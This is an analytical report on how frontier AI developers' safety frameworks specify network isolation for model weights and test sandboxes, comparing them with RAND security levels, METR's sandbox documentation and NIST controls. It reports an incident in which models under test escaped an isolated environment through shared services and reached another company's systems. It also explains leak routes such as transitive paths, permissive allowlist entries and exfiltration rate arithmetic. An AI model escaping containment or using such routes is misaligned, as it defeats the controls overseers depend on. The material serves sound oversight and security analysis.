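# Network isolation in frontier AI developers' safety commitments: what is specified and how to check it

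## What network isolation is and where AI developers promise it

Network isolation means limiting which other computers a system can exchange data with. The companies that build the most capable AI models rely on it for the servers that hold a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and for the environments where they test what a model can do. An isolation claim is any published statement that a system has no connection to other networks, or only a limited one. These companies' isolation claims came under scrutiny in July 2026, when OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models under test had got out of an isolated environment and into another company's systems. Anthropic then searched its own test records and found three incidents of unintended internet access.

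### Two dangers and the rules they need

An early version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company's public policy on severe risks, gives two examples of what containment has to prevent: someone stealing a model and using it to make weapons of mass destruction, and a model that "autonomously escapes during internal use". The two call for different rules, though both sound like reasons to keep a system off the network.

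RAND (2024), an American research organisation, explained why a model's weights need protecting from theft. Training a frontier model takes huge amounts of computing power and data, but a thief who copies the weights doesn't have to train it. The thief needs only the computers to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, and can then use it without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. RAND also noted that a frontier model's weights run to terabytes, which makes copying them easier to spot or stop.

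Anthropic based a control on that fact. In May 2025 it announced "preliminary" limits on egress bandwidth, the rate at which data can leave a system or network. A terabyte takes under seventeen minutes to transfer at one gigabyte per second, but eleven and a half days at one megabyte per second, which gives the security team time to notice. Anthropic says it wants the limit low enough to make theft before detection very difficult, even for an attacker who has already broken into much of the company.

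A cap on data volume does almost nothing to stop a running model from reaching systems it should not. A request to log in to someone else's server takes a few hundred bytes, so a limit that would delay a terabyte transfer for days lets it through at once. RAND made a similar point in July 2026 about research secrets, which can leak through channels as narrow as a conversation or a visible screen. A rule to prevent this kind of access has to name the destinations the model may contact and what it may do there.

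The two dangers also usually arise on different machines. When a model under test writes code, the code normally runs in a sandbox, a confined computing environment. If the model writes a script to sort a file, for example, the test software runs the script in a temporary environment and then deletes that environment. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes a set-up in which the model runs elsewhere and the test software sends the model's commands into the sandbox, so the weights stay outside. A developer could therefore protect its weight servers well but leave its sandboxes open to the internet, or do the reverse. Readers can't judge whether the tests are isolated from a statement that the weights are secure.

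Complete isolation is rarely an option for the weights either. RAND assumed that commercial models must stay available online to paying customers, which limits how far a developer can isolate the servers that run them.

Defending against thieves and containing a model overlap in one case, when a model tries to copy its own weights out. A bandwidth cap works as well against that as it does against a thief. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) treat misaligned models as a distinct form of insider threat in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for resisting the most capable state hackers. They expect defences against states to cover much of this threat, but their first draft has no measures specific to it.

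### The terms

Egress filtering is any limit on outgoing traffic. Anthropic's bandwidth cap limits its volume, while a firewall that stops a test machine from contacting file-sharing sites limits its destinations.

Default deny is a rule that blocks every connection nobody has expressly permitted. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, uses this rule on Hawk, the platform where it runs its tests. According to the platform's documentation, *Sandbox Network Isolation*, a Hawk sandbox can by default only look up names inside its own cluster and talk to the other containers in the same test.

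An allowlist is a list of the destinations a system may contact. One of METR's sample lists has two entries, both hosts that supply Python packages. A Hawk allowlist can also be a single asterisk, which stands for the whole internet, so readers can't tell from the word "allowlist" alone whether access is restricted.

Even a short allowlist can give broad access. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a flaw in Cowork, a desktop product whose allowlist included Anthropic's programming interface. Cowork needs that connection to work, but the same address accepted file uploads to any customer's account. Nothing checked whose account a request belonged to, so a user's files could be sent to another customer's account through a permitted destination. Anthropic now suggests thinking of each allowlist entry as a "capability grant", meaning that it gives access to every function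 available at that address.

A proxy is a server that makes outside requests for a system that cannot make them itself. On Hawk's strict setting, a proxy outside the sandbox lets a test copy a code repository from GitHub but blocks it from uploading changes. METR warns that this restricts only the type of request, so the web address in a permitted request can still carry information out.

Segmentation divides a network into zones and controls the traffic between them. For example, Thiergart and colleagues put every machine that directly handles protected weights into "Weight Enclaves" with a physical limit on outgoing bandwidth, while researchers work in the wider network around the enclaves.

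An air gap is physical separation, with no wired or wireless link to an outside network. *Glossary Cybersecurity Terms* (2020), from the American cybersecurity agency CISA, adds that any logical connection across the gap must not be automated, which still allows an engineer to carry files across on an encrypted drive. The draft SL5 network has an air gap from all external networks, but encrypted links may join its own buildings in different cities. This is consistent because an air gap is always between two particular things, so a developer that claims to have one should say what it separates from what.

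### Isolation from the host and isolation from the network

Every sandbox runs on a physical machine, called its host. Preventing the model's code from taking over the host and keeping it off the network are separate problems, so UK AISI's sandboxing protocol rates them on separate axes. A third axis covers which tools the model gets.

The two usual ways to separate code from its host are containers and virtual machines. A container gives a program its own view of files and processes but normally shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system. A virtual machine has its own kernel. Anthropic says the one Cowork uses also has its own filesystem and process table, and can access only the folders on the user's computer that the user has shared with it. A virtual machine is harder for code to escape than a container, which is why UK AISI offers one for high-risk tests.

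Neither choice determines what the code can reach over the network. On Hawk's standard setting, many containers run with no kernel boundary, but their network is still closed by default. Someone could also configure a Hawk virtual machine with the asterisk allowlist, which would put the model's code behind a strong kernel boundary but let it reach the whole internet. So a developer who writes that its tests run "in virtual machines" has made no claim about the network. OpenAI likewise explains in its technical report on the July incident that its research environment was meant to control a container's network boundary separately from the container.

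The two are still connected by where the network rule runs. If the rule runs inside a machine that the model's code can take over, the code can switch it off. METR therefore enforces the rules for one class of virtual machine from outside the machine. On the tightest setting, the virtual machine has no network card.

### How "no direct internet access" can be true and still mislead

A small test network might have five parts. A sandbox runs the model's code. A package server keeps copies of software libraries so tests can install them without using public sites. An internal service downloads files for the package server and several teams. A gateway carries approved traffic out of the company. The fifth part is the internet.

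| From | To | Rule | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Package server | Open | Install libraries |
| Sandbox | Internal service, gateway, internet | Blocked | None |
| Package server | Internal service | Open | Fetch libraries it does not yet hold |
| Internal service | Gateway | Open | Download files for several teams |
| Gateway | Internet | Open | Carry approved traffic |

An inspector tries to open a website from inside the sandbox. The attempt fails, as it should, and the statement "the sandbox has no direct internet access" is true.

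Now the model's code requests a library that the package server does not have. The package server requests it from the internal service, which sends a request through the gateway to a public site, and the library comes back along the same route. Code in the sandbox has caused internet traffic and received outside data without breaking any rule in the table. An indirect connection like this one reaches an outside network through another system. OpenAI calls it "transitive".

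How much data can travel along such a route depends on the machines in between. If the package server accepts only a library's name and version, and the gateway lets the internal service contact only two public package sites, very little can get out, perhaps a few characters hidden in a made-up library name. If the gateway instead lets the internal service contact any site, the sandbox's isolation depends entirely on the package server and the internal service behaving as intended. A flaw in either means that the sandbox's own firewall rule no longer isolates it, even though the rule is still in force and correct.

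Each open connection can be treated as an arrow. "No direct internet access" means that no arrow runs from the sandbox to the internet. "No internet access, direct or indirect" is a far stronger statement, because it means that no chain of arrows, of any length, leads from the sandbox to the internet. In the table, the sandbox has a direct arrow to one machine and a chain to all four other parts.

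To make the stronger statement true, the company has to remove an arrow that every chain depends on. For example, it could cut the package server's link to the internal service and have staff load the libraries in advance. The statement becomes false again if someone adds a second route, such as a logging server that accepts records from the sandbox and has its own link to the gateway. This can happen without any change to the sandbox's access to the internet or the package server.

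OpenAI's test environment was set up similarly, with internal copies of packages in place of the public sites. After the incident, the company wrote, accurately, that the environment gave its models no "direct Internet access". It acknowledged in its technical report that this restriction was insufficient where a workload could reach and exploit shared services that had paths to the outside.

### The documents that carry isolation claims

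Isolation claims may appear in five kinds of document, which commit the developer to very different degrees. Senate Bill 53 (California, 2025), enacted that September, provides the clearest legal basis. Its main duties apply to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. New York and Illinois have since enacted laws on similar subjects, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

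California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The developer must not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance with the framework, catastrophic risk from its models, or how it manages that risk. Statements that are made in good faith and are reasonable in the circumstances are exempt. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue.

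| Document | What the developer puts in it | How far it binds the developer in California |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Its policy on severe risks and the safeguards it will apply | It must comply with its own text, but may change the text if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days |
| System card | The tests and safeguards for one model, at release | It may use the card to meet the law's reporting duty; the rule on false statements can apply, but the card is no promise to keep the same set-up |
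| Risk report | Its assessment of the danger its models pose with safeguards in place | Mainly the rule on false statements, plus anything the framework promises about such reports |
| Engineering post | How its staff built a system and what went wrong | No duty to publish one or to go on working as described; the rule on false statements applies only if the post touches on catastrophic risk or the framework |
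| Incident report | What happened and what it is changing | The rule on false statements, within the same limits; the duty to notify the state covers few incidents |

The framework binds a developer most strongly, but only to what it contains. The law requires a developer to describe how it secures unreleased weights and, separately, how it manages catastrophic risk from using its models internally. These requirements roughly match the two dangers, but the law doesn't prescribe a network rule for either. The Attorney General could more easily prove that a company broke a promise of default deny on every test sandbox than a promise of "appropriate isolation". Developers may also redact details to protect their cybersecurity, but they must describe the character of the redaction and keep the full text for five years.

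For incident reporting, this law counts theft of model weights or loss of control of a model as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not cover the OpenAI incident. Reports to the state are exempt from public records requests.

Developers tend to describe their networks most specifically in engineering posts and incident reports, where they have the least obligation to keep things as described. In its incident report, for example, OpenAI now rules out direct and transitive internet access for high-risk workloads, apart from a controlled service that some of them may use. This promise is precise, but outsiders could do more with it if it were in the company's framework.

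### Five questions to put to any claim

The same five questions work for all of these documents. METR's documentation for Hawk shows what usable answers look like.

1. Which system does the claim cover? Weight servers and test sandboxes need separate answers, and so may two kinds of sandbox. METR states that the specific guarantees for its default sandboxes do not carry over to tests run through other providers.

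2. Which connections does it permit? A full answer lists the destinations, and then the destinations that each of those can reach in turn. For the five-part network above, the first list has one entry and the second ends at the internet.

3. What enforces the limit? It might be a firewall, a proxy or a missing network card, and it matters whether the model's code could alter it. A line in the prompt telling the model that it is offline enforces nothing.

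4. How does anyone check it? METR tells users not to assume that one of its protections is in use without looking at the configuration the system has actually generated. A test from inside the sandbox is better evidence than a design document, and either is better than silence.

5. What exceptions exist? Even a Hawk container set to have no network at all can accept remote logins when a human, instead of a model, is taking the test on the standard setting. METR documents that exception and the reason for it, so a reader can judge whether it matters.

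## What the safety frameworks commit to on networks

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, contains no rule about network connections. It commits the company to maintaining its "ASL-3 protections", whose network measures, including the limit on outgoing bandwidth, appear in a May 2025 report. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) ties recommended security levels for model weights to thresholds of dangerous capability, but lets the company accept a lower level if it judges that adequate.

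Both companies treat security mainly as protection against theft, as other developers do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve companies, including OpenAI, Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA. One shared element is "model weight security", which METR defines as measures to keep unauthorised actors away from the weights. That element does not cover test sandboxes, so readers have to look for those separately in each policy.

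### How the documents answer the five questions

Anthropic sets out its commitments in its policy, in a May 2025 activation report that explains how it put the ASL-3 protections in place, and in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, last changed on 19 October 2026, that sets goals for future work. Google DeepMind puts its commitments in one framework.

| Document | Which system | Permitted connections | What enforces the limit | How anyone checks | Exceptions |
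|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, policy 3.4 | Weights; internal use of models in general terms | None listed | No network control named; refers to "ASL-3 protections" | Regular risk reports, outside review in some cases | Measures may change if they stay equally robust |
| Anthropic, activation report | Environments that hold weights | No destinations listed; a limit on outgoing data, rate not given | Bandwidth controls and segmentation | Monitoring, audits, penetration tests | They exist, but there is no list |
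| Anthropic, roadmap | Prototype research environments; planned isolated systems for running models | None listed | Not described | Anthropic reports on its own progress | Goals may change |
| Google DeepMind, framework 3.1 | Weights | None listed in its risk process | A security level tied to the capability threshold | Penetration tests and other assessments | A lower level, if Google judges it adequate |

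The second question gets the weakest answers. None of these documents gives a list of permitted destinations, even for the weight servers.

### Anthropic's plans and its recommendations

Anthropic sets out most of its policy in a table with a row for each of four dangerous capabilities. One column lists what the company expects to do regardless of what other developers do. The next lists "ambitious industry-wide recommendations", which Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to following unilaterally. Anyone who quotes the table without checking the column may present a recommendation as a commitment.

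Anthropic recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for two kinds of model: those that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, and those that could automate AI research. SL4 is the fourth of five security levels that RAND proposed in 2024. It is meant to stop most standard operations by the most capable state hackers, but not their top-priority operations, which SL5 covers. Anthropic's own plan for the weapons case, however, is protections "at least as strong" as ASL-3, applied to more uses of the model. For automated research, its plan includes experimental security projects and much fuller logging of internal work, but no security level.

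The recommended level can also change. Anthropic ties it to the strongest plausible attackers who are not bound by a credible safety regime covering the whole industry. Parties inside such a regime would not have to treat each other as threats to their weights, so even a company that followed the recommendation exactly might need less than SL4.

The recommendations do bind Anthropic if it has, or is about to have, a model that crosses the automated research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development and deployment as needed until it has one. If instead all competitors with such a model have strong safety measures, Anthropic promises to match or exceed their overall risk reduction. The blogger thezvi pointed out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy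 v3* that the policy omits the most likely situation, in which a strong competitor has worse safety measures. The policy allows Anthropic to pause in that case but doesn't require it to.

Anthropic's reason for the split is a collective action problem. If one careful developer stops to build defences while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. Anthropic says it asks for "strong arguments" instead of listing controls because it used to define its safety levels by specific lists and found them "overly rigid" for future models.

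Thezvi objects that somebody has to decide whether an argument is strong, and for now that is presumably the developer making it. Anthropic partly agrees, since it wants outside bodies to judge such arguments eventually. Until they do, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk report is adequate. Anthropic's point about rigid lists has some force for defences against attackers who keep changing their methods, but less for network rules. A rule such as "Test sandboxes cannot open connections to the internet" would be as useful next year as it is now, and much easier to check than an argument.

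For models that might act on their own, Anthropic's plan is mostly to report on the models' capabilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall level of risk. The recommendation in the adjacent column mentions "internal compartmentalization", meaning dividing up what a model can access inside the company, along with restricting or monitoring the model's behaviour. These measures could include network rules, but neither column specifies any. Anthropic discusses containment in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a separate post that is not part of the policy.

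### What "ASL-3 protections" include

In its current policy, Anthropic promises to "maintain or improve" its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. It summarises the security protections as "a number of noteworthy security controls", and readers have to consult older documents to find out what those controls are.

The oldest detailed list of controls dates from October 2024, when Anthropic described what it was planning. It has seventeen entries, from checks on third-party software to fake model weights used as bait for intruders. None of them limits outgoing traffic, though a few would help indirectly. For example, the security team would review every infrastructure change, which could catch someone opening a new route out of a protected system. But Anthropic called the list "non-binding", so even a clear network rule would have been only a plan.

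The formal standard in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required the company to be highly protected against most attackers' attempts to steal model weights. The policy called for strong perimeters and access controls, which Anthropic expected to include physical security, encryption, cloud security and limits on access to the weights. It did not specify which network controls to use.

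Version 2.2 also defined "most attackers" to include criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate spies and untargeted state campaigns. The definition excluded state programmes that single out Anthropic and about ten non-state groups with the resources of a state. The standard covered only what Anthropic called "basic" insider risk, from employees without access to the systems that process weights. It left out employees who have that access or can request it, although they are best placed to copy the weights. Anthropic reasoned that few employees could do this, and that the weapons threat it had in mind was more likely to come from many people getting round a model's safeguards than from theft.

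Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy mentioned an isolated network in one passage. If a model needed ASL-3 security before Anthropic could provide it, the company could use a temporary measure that gave the same assurance, such as storing the weights in a "single-purpose, isolated network". If no temporary measure was good enough, Anthropic would delete the weights. Version 3.4 has neither the example nor the rule about deletion, so the isolated network is not a current commitment.

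The most specific network wording is in the activation report. By then Anthropic had introduced more than 100 new controls. It described four relevant to networks:

- the "preliminary" bandwidth limits on the environments that hold weights
- segmentation, named once without saying which zones it separates
- intrusion detection systems that monitor the network continuously
- "logical separation" in the systems of partners that host its models

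The last of these comes from a list of requirements for partners, which also includes access approval, audit logs and penetration tests but not a bandwidth limit. Anthropic introduces the list with "including", so partners may have to meet other requirements too, but the report does not establish that a copy of the weights on a partner's servers has the same limit as a copy on Anthropic's own. A reader should ask whether the limit applies in each place where the company keeps its weights.

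Anthropic also acknowledged gaps in its controls, listing "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its next steps. It didn't say which controls had exceptions, so it's unclear whether the bandwidth limit is one of them.

It isn't clear that Anthropic has to keep the bandwidth limit. The current policy allows the specifics of the May 2025 controls to change as long as the measures remain at least as robust. Anthropic could replace the limit with a different defence, decide that the new defence was as good, and stay within its policy.

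Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months. When it describes a safeguard in one of these reports, it promises either to keep its practice in line with the description or to track and report noteworthy changes. This makes it harder for Anthropic to drop a network limit described in a risk report without disclosing the change, though it may still drop the limit.

Anthropic's policy provides for limited outside review. About once a year, a third party reviews whether the company has followed the policy's main procedures. That reviewer could find that a risk report came out late, but the review does not cover whether the safeguards work. The policy guarantees a full external review of a risk report only when the report covers a model past the automated research threshold and the public version leaves out information that matters for judging the risk. The Long-Term Benefit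 Trust, which helps oversee the company, can request other reviews. In a full external review, the reviewers get the report with very few redactions and can expect answers to some questions, but the policy does not promise them access to the network configuration.

### How a bandwidth limit slows theft

The delay that a bandwidth limit imposes on a thief follows from a simple division:

time = size of the weights ÷ rate at which the thief can send data.

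Anthropic has not published its limit, so the figures here are assumptions. A model with one trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. A thief could first compress the weights to half a byte each, which would reduce the total to half a terabyte but usually make the model somewhat worse.

| Rate available to the thief | Time for 2 terabytes | Time for 0.5 terabytes |
|---|---|---|
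| 1 gigabyte per second | 33 minutes | 8 minutes |
| 100 megabytes per second | 5.6 hours | 1.4 hours |
| 1 megabyte per second | 23 days | 5.8 days |
| 0.2 megabytes per second | 116 days | 29 days |

The company can also calculate the transfer limit from the time it needs to detect a theft. If its security team needs 60 days to be confident of noticing, it must limit the thief to less than about 0.39 megabytes per second, which is two terabytes divided by 60 days. For the compressed copy, the limit is about 0.1 megabytes per second.

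The thief can use only the part of the limit that customer traffic leaves free. Suppose the servers send customers one million tokens (the fragments of text that a model produces) per second. At roughly four bytes per token, that is four megabytes per second. The company sets the limit at five megabytes per second to leave room for busy periods. A thief who has taken over the servers can use the spare megabyte per second, and so needs 23 days to send the full copy. If customer traffic falls to one megabyte per second at night, the thief can send four times as much without exceeding the limit.

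An alarm for unusual traffic makes this much harder. If it goes off whenever traffic is more than 5% above normal for that hour, a thief avoiding detection can add only 0.2 megabytes per second when normal traffic is four megabytes per second, and even less at night. The full copy now takes at least 116 days. The alarm causes most of the delay in this example, though a company is more likely to advertise the limit. In Anthropic's account, which pairs the two, unusual bandwidth use reveals a possible theft, and security systems can then block the traffic.

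A traffic limit gives less protection as customer traffic grows. If the same company's traffic rises tenfold and it raises the limit in proportion, the spare capacity becomes ten megabytes per second, and copying the model takes 2.3 days. To keep its original safety margin, the company would need a tighter alarm, separate limits for separate groups of servers, or a larger model. A second route out with the same spare capacity would halve the copying time, and a limit on network traffic does not stop someone from carrying out a drive.

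Anthropic described a second benefit that doesn't depend on the rate. To set a limit, its staff had to find out how data was leaving its internal systems, and this improved their ability to detect and respond to attacks. That is plausible, since nobody can sensibly limit a connection they don't know about. The company called the limits an experimental control and a step towards air-gapped networks, which it thought might "eventually" be necessary for weights. It expected to get the limits as low as it wanted "over time", which implies that they were not yet that low in May 2025.

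To be more specific, a developer could publish the shortest time in which anyone could copy a full set of weights through all permitted routes combined. This figure would be more informative than the word "preliminary" and would reveal less than a network diagram.

### The roadmap and the air gap

Anthropic describes its work on air gaps in its roadmap, where it changed its estimate of what was feasible during 2026. Its *Previous goals* page archives the earlier versions. In February, the company planned to choose one to three ambitious security projects by 1 April. One candidate was a very small-scale model of a secure research environment, with isolated networks, matching physical security and "green lines" for limited remote connections. Anthropic chose it and planned to list the necessary components and complete a preliminary cost analysis by 15 May.

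On 5 May, it moved the deadline to 30 September so that staff could first work on ordinary security improvements. It also said that, after early discussions, it was "skeptical that isolated networks are a feasible path forward" within one to two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive.

By October, Anthropic was more positive. It had built prototype environments and run workloads in them to measure how much they would reduce productivity. It had studied the systems that would take longest to adapt for air-gapped operation, listed the controls it would need, and begun putting them into production. It had not focused on the corresponding physical security. It also announced plans to deploy inference systems, which run trained models to answer requests, in isolated environments "in the near future".

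This is more detail than most of Anthropic's policy wording gives on networks, but it still isn't a checkable claim of isolation. Anthropic gave no date for the inference systems and did not say which models they would run or what they would be isolated from. A system that serves only Anthropic's researchers could be isolated much more completely than one that serves the public. The "green lines" in the earlier plan leave the same uncertainty, because the isolation of a network with a few remote connections depends on what those connections allow.

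In the roadmap, Anthropic considers it plausible that its systems could automate large amounts of top-level research "as soon as early 2027". That is one of the thresholds at which it recommends security around SL4 for the industry. Its broad goal for hardening its internal systems is to make "a strong majority" of a list of improvements by 1 July 2027, so its systems could reach the threshold before the improvements are in place. That would not break a commitment, because Anthropic describes roadmap goals as public targets and "not hard commitments". It promises to report whether it meets them and to try not to weaken a goal merely because it has failed to reach it.

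### Anthropic's separate framework for California

Shortly before California's Senate Bill 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, to comply with the law. It announced that the older policy would remain voluntary and would describe what the company considers best practice, even where that differs from the law.

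The compliance framework covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage by AI; and loss of control. It also covers the protection of model weights and the response to safety incidents. A network promise in this document would carry more legal weight than the same words in the Responsible Scaling Policy, which is voluntary. If Anthropic broke a promise that appeared only in that policy, the Attorney General would probably have to rely on the rule against misleading statements.

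Anyone who cites "Anthropic's safety framework" should therefore name the document and the version. The voluntary policy changed five times between February and July 2026. Anthropic logs each change at the end of the document, so a reader can check whether a quoted sentence is still in force.

### Google DeepMind's security levels

Google DeepMind's safety framework defines "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without safeguards. Version 3.1, published on 17 April 2026, added "Tracked Capability Levels" for significant risks that appear earlier. Some of these levels concern misuse, such as help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Others concern a model's ability to do AI research or act against its developers' intentions.

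When a model reaches one of the critical levels, Google DeepMind looks at two groups of safeguards. Security safeguards protect the weights from theft or unauthorised modification. Deployment safeguards, such as safety training and monitoring, cover the model's behaviour in use. Each critical level has a recommended level of security. According to the newsletter analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the new version raises the recommendation for misuse to "Security Level 2+", which is the second of RAND's levels plus measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers.

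However, Google may continue without the recommended security level if "we otherwise assess that the level of security applied is adequate". Google says this might apply, for example, if the existing security matches or exceeds what protects other models with similar capabilities or risks, or if the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the dangers. The tracked level on AI research and misalignment has no recommended security level, so the only test is whether Google considers the security adequate.

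If the recommended level called for a strict limit on outgoing traffic and Google had not yet installed one, Google could continue by pointing to a competitor that had a similar model and no such limit. A reader therefore can't infer from the model's capability level that a particular network control is in place, and would have to check whether Google applied the recommended level or accepted something else. The same newsletter analysis criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited outside accountability, and this clause is a good example.

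Google's argument for the flexibility resembles Anthropic's. Google writes that some safeguards do much less for society unless all the relevant companies adopt them. This argument is reasonable for theft, because extra security at Google prevents little harm if a thief can take an equally capable model from a less careful company.

The collective action argument doesn't apply to a model that reaches outside systems during a test. If Google closes the network around its own sandbox, its model cannot attack anyone through it, whatever other companies do. Neither company's argument is therefore a reason to leave a rule requiring this out of its framework.

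Google's acceptance rules give little protection while a model is being tested. For misuse risks, Google requires adequate deployment safeguards only before external release. For AI research and misalignment risks, it also requires them before high-risk internal deployment. It does not require them in either case for "further development", which seems to include many tests on unreleased models. The security requirement continues during development, but it covers the model's weights, so Google could meet both requirements while a model under test had an open connection to the internet.

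## What the cited security standards require of a network

When frontier developers rate the protection of their model weights, they mostly use the five security levels that RAND proposed in 2024. RAND defined each level by the attacker it should stop. It then consulted about thirty experts and drew up a benchmark for each level, a list of the minimum measures likely to be enough to stop that attacker. Each level includes all the measures in the levels below it.

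### RAND's five levels

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Main network measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and skilled hackers whose attacks have no particular target | A commercial firewall; encryption when weights cross an untrusted network |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | A guest network separate from the work network; access to weights only from the internal network or through an encrypted tunnel |
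| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | A cloud network reserved for sensitive data; interfaces that make the weights hard to copy |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Weights physically separate from the outside world, with a few managed connections; a hardware limit on total output |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, or special hardware that cannot release the weights |

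None of the measures RAND names at SL1 or SL2 would stop a weight server from opening a connection to any site on the internet. SL2 also does not cover insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

The measures become specific at SL3. Staff may no longer read the weights directly, and RAND suggests three ways for them to work instead:

- They use a program that the security team has certified as hard to abuse, such as one that accepts text and returns only the model's answer.
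- They run any code they like on a server that limits its total output, for example to less than 1% of the weights' size per year.
- They work freely in an isolated room, on machines with no network connection and no working USB or Bluetooth, and security staff make sure that no storage device enters or leaves.

The isolated room is the first form of physical separation in RAND's scale, but it is optional. A developer could reach SL3 with the other methods without disconnecting anything.

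Anyone assessing an output limit should add up the individual quotas, because RAND's own examples are inconsistent for a one-terabyte model. A limit of one per cent of the model a year would allow 10 gigabytes. RAND also suggests giving each approved researcher one gigabyte a month, which is 12 gigabytes a year for one person and 600 gigabytes for fifty, the maximum number of researchers in its example. An intruder with all fifty accounts could remove the whole model in five months by compressing the weights from 16 bits each to four, which RAND warns is possible.

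Physical separation becomes a requirement at SL4. The weights may exist only in protected set-ups, which can be as small as one server or as large as a data centre. If the set-up is a data centre, the company's own offices count as outside. Some connections remain, so this isn't an air gap, but hardware has to limit what they can carry. RAND gives the example of limiting total output to 5% of the weights' size per year, which could be done with low-bandwidth cables.

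RAND gives two alternatives at SL5, its highest security level. The first is a completely isolated network. No more than 50 gigabytes a month may leave it by any means, including drives and paper, and several people must approve each transfer. RAND expected developers to train models there and to do any research that needs direct access to the weights. It expected them to serve customers without an air gap, using the second alternative, a tamper-proof device that runs the model but cannot output its weights. RAND knew of no such device in 2024.

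The 50-gigabyte allowance adds up to 600 gigabytes a year, which for a two-terabyte model is six times the 5% in RAND's SL4 example. The SL4 limit still applies to network connections, so the larger allowance mainly benefits people carrying data out by hand. For data removed that way, the protection comes more from the reviewers than from the size of the allowance.

### NIST controls that an assessor can test

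RAND's SL3 measures include default deny only by reference, through SP 800-171, a set of requirements for American government contractors from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). SP 800-171 requires contractors to block network traffic by default and allow it only by exception. At SL4, RAND adds the controls in FedRAMP High, a demanding government standard for cloud services that has the same rule. A developer that claims to meet the SL3 benchmark therefore implies that it uses default deny on the systems that hold its weights, though few readers would know this.

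Both sets draw on SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security controls. A control is a short instruction, often with blanks for the organisation to fill in. Numbers in brackets mark enhancements, which add to the basic control.

| Control | What it requires | What the organisation fills in | A possible test |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC-7, boundary protection | Control traffic at the system's edge and at key points inside; connect to outside networks only through managed interfaces | Whether public-facing parts are physically or logically separate | Compare the list of interfaces with the connections in traffic records |
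| SC-7(5), deny by default | Block all network traffic except approved exceptions | Whether the rule applies at managed interfaces, on named systems or both | From inside, try a destination that is not on the allowlist |
| SC-7(10), prevent exfiltration | Stop information from leaking out, and test for leaks | How often to run the tests | Try to send out a harmless marked file |
| SC-7(21), isolate components | Put a boundary around chosen parts of a system | Which parts, and which work they support | Try to connect from a neighbouring system |
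| AC-4, information flow | Enforce approved rules on where information may travel, within a system and between connected systems | The rules | Enter marked data at one end and look for it at every exit |

A developer that writes "we follow SC-7" tells readers only that it manages its network boundary in some way. A statement such as "We apply SC-7(5) to every test sandbox, in both directions, with these two exceptions" is specific enough that someone could quickly show it to be wrong if it were.

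Whether a network passes also depends on the choice of control. The five-part test network described earlier would pass a test of SC-7(5) at the sandbox's firewall, even though the sandbox can reach the internet indirectly through the package server. AC-4 can catch that indirect connection because it covers flows between connected systems, but only if the company writes a suitable rule. The network fails under the rule "no information from a sandbox may reach the internet by any route" but passes under "sandboxes may contact only the package server". NIST notes that AC-4 also applies to routing and to the system that looks up internet names, both of which a rule about web traffic alone would miss.

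NIST wrote these controls for computer systems in general, and they fit AI data centres imperfectly. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* warns that monitoring methods used on office networks may not work at the data rates of AI systems. It recommends adapting a proven baseline until an AI-specific standard exists. NIST is working on such adaptations, called overlays, for AI systems and components such as model weights.

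### "Roughly in line with SL4", read literally

Anthropic recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for some future models. If a developer adopted that phrase as a commitment and readers took it literally, it would imply these network measures:

- The weights exist only in physically separate set-ups, with a defined list of connections to the outside.
- Hardware limits the total output of all those connections.
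- Every outside connection passes through simple, special-purpose hardware that cannot run arbitrary code.
- Staff remove or disable communication parts that the machines don't need, such as Wi-Fi modules and USB ports.
- Every communication has to match a small set of known behaviours, and anything else raises an alert.
- Monitoring records go to a place where nobody can edit them, for example over a link that physically carries data in one direction.
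- Software inside the set-up continually tries to copy itself and contact an address on the internet, to test the isolation. People look for routes out by hand as well.
- The measures from the lower levels apply too, including default deny.

The output limit would be the hardest to meet. For a two-terabyte model, 5% a year is about 3.2 kilobytes per second, or roughly 800 four-byte tokens per second. A thief who took over one set-up would need 20 years to copy the full weights, or five years for a version compressed to a quarter of the size. But a company that sends customers one million tokens per second would need about 1,250 set-ups, each with its own copy of the model and its own limit. A thief who controlled all of them could copy a different part of the weights from each and finish in under six days. RAND gives no combined limit for several set-ups and says the right threshold needs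 more research.

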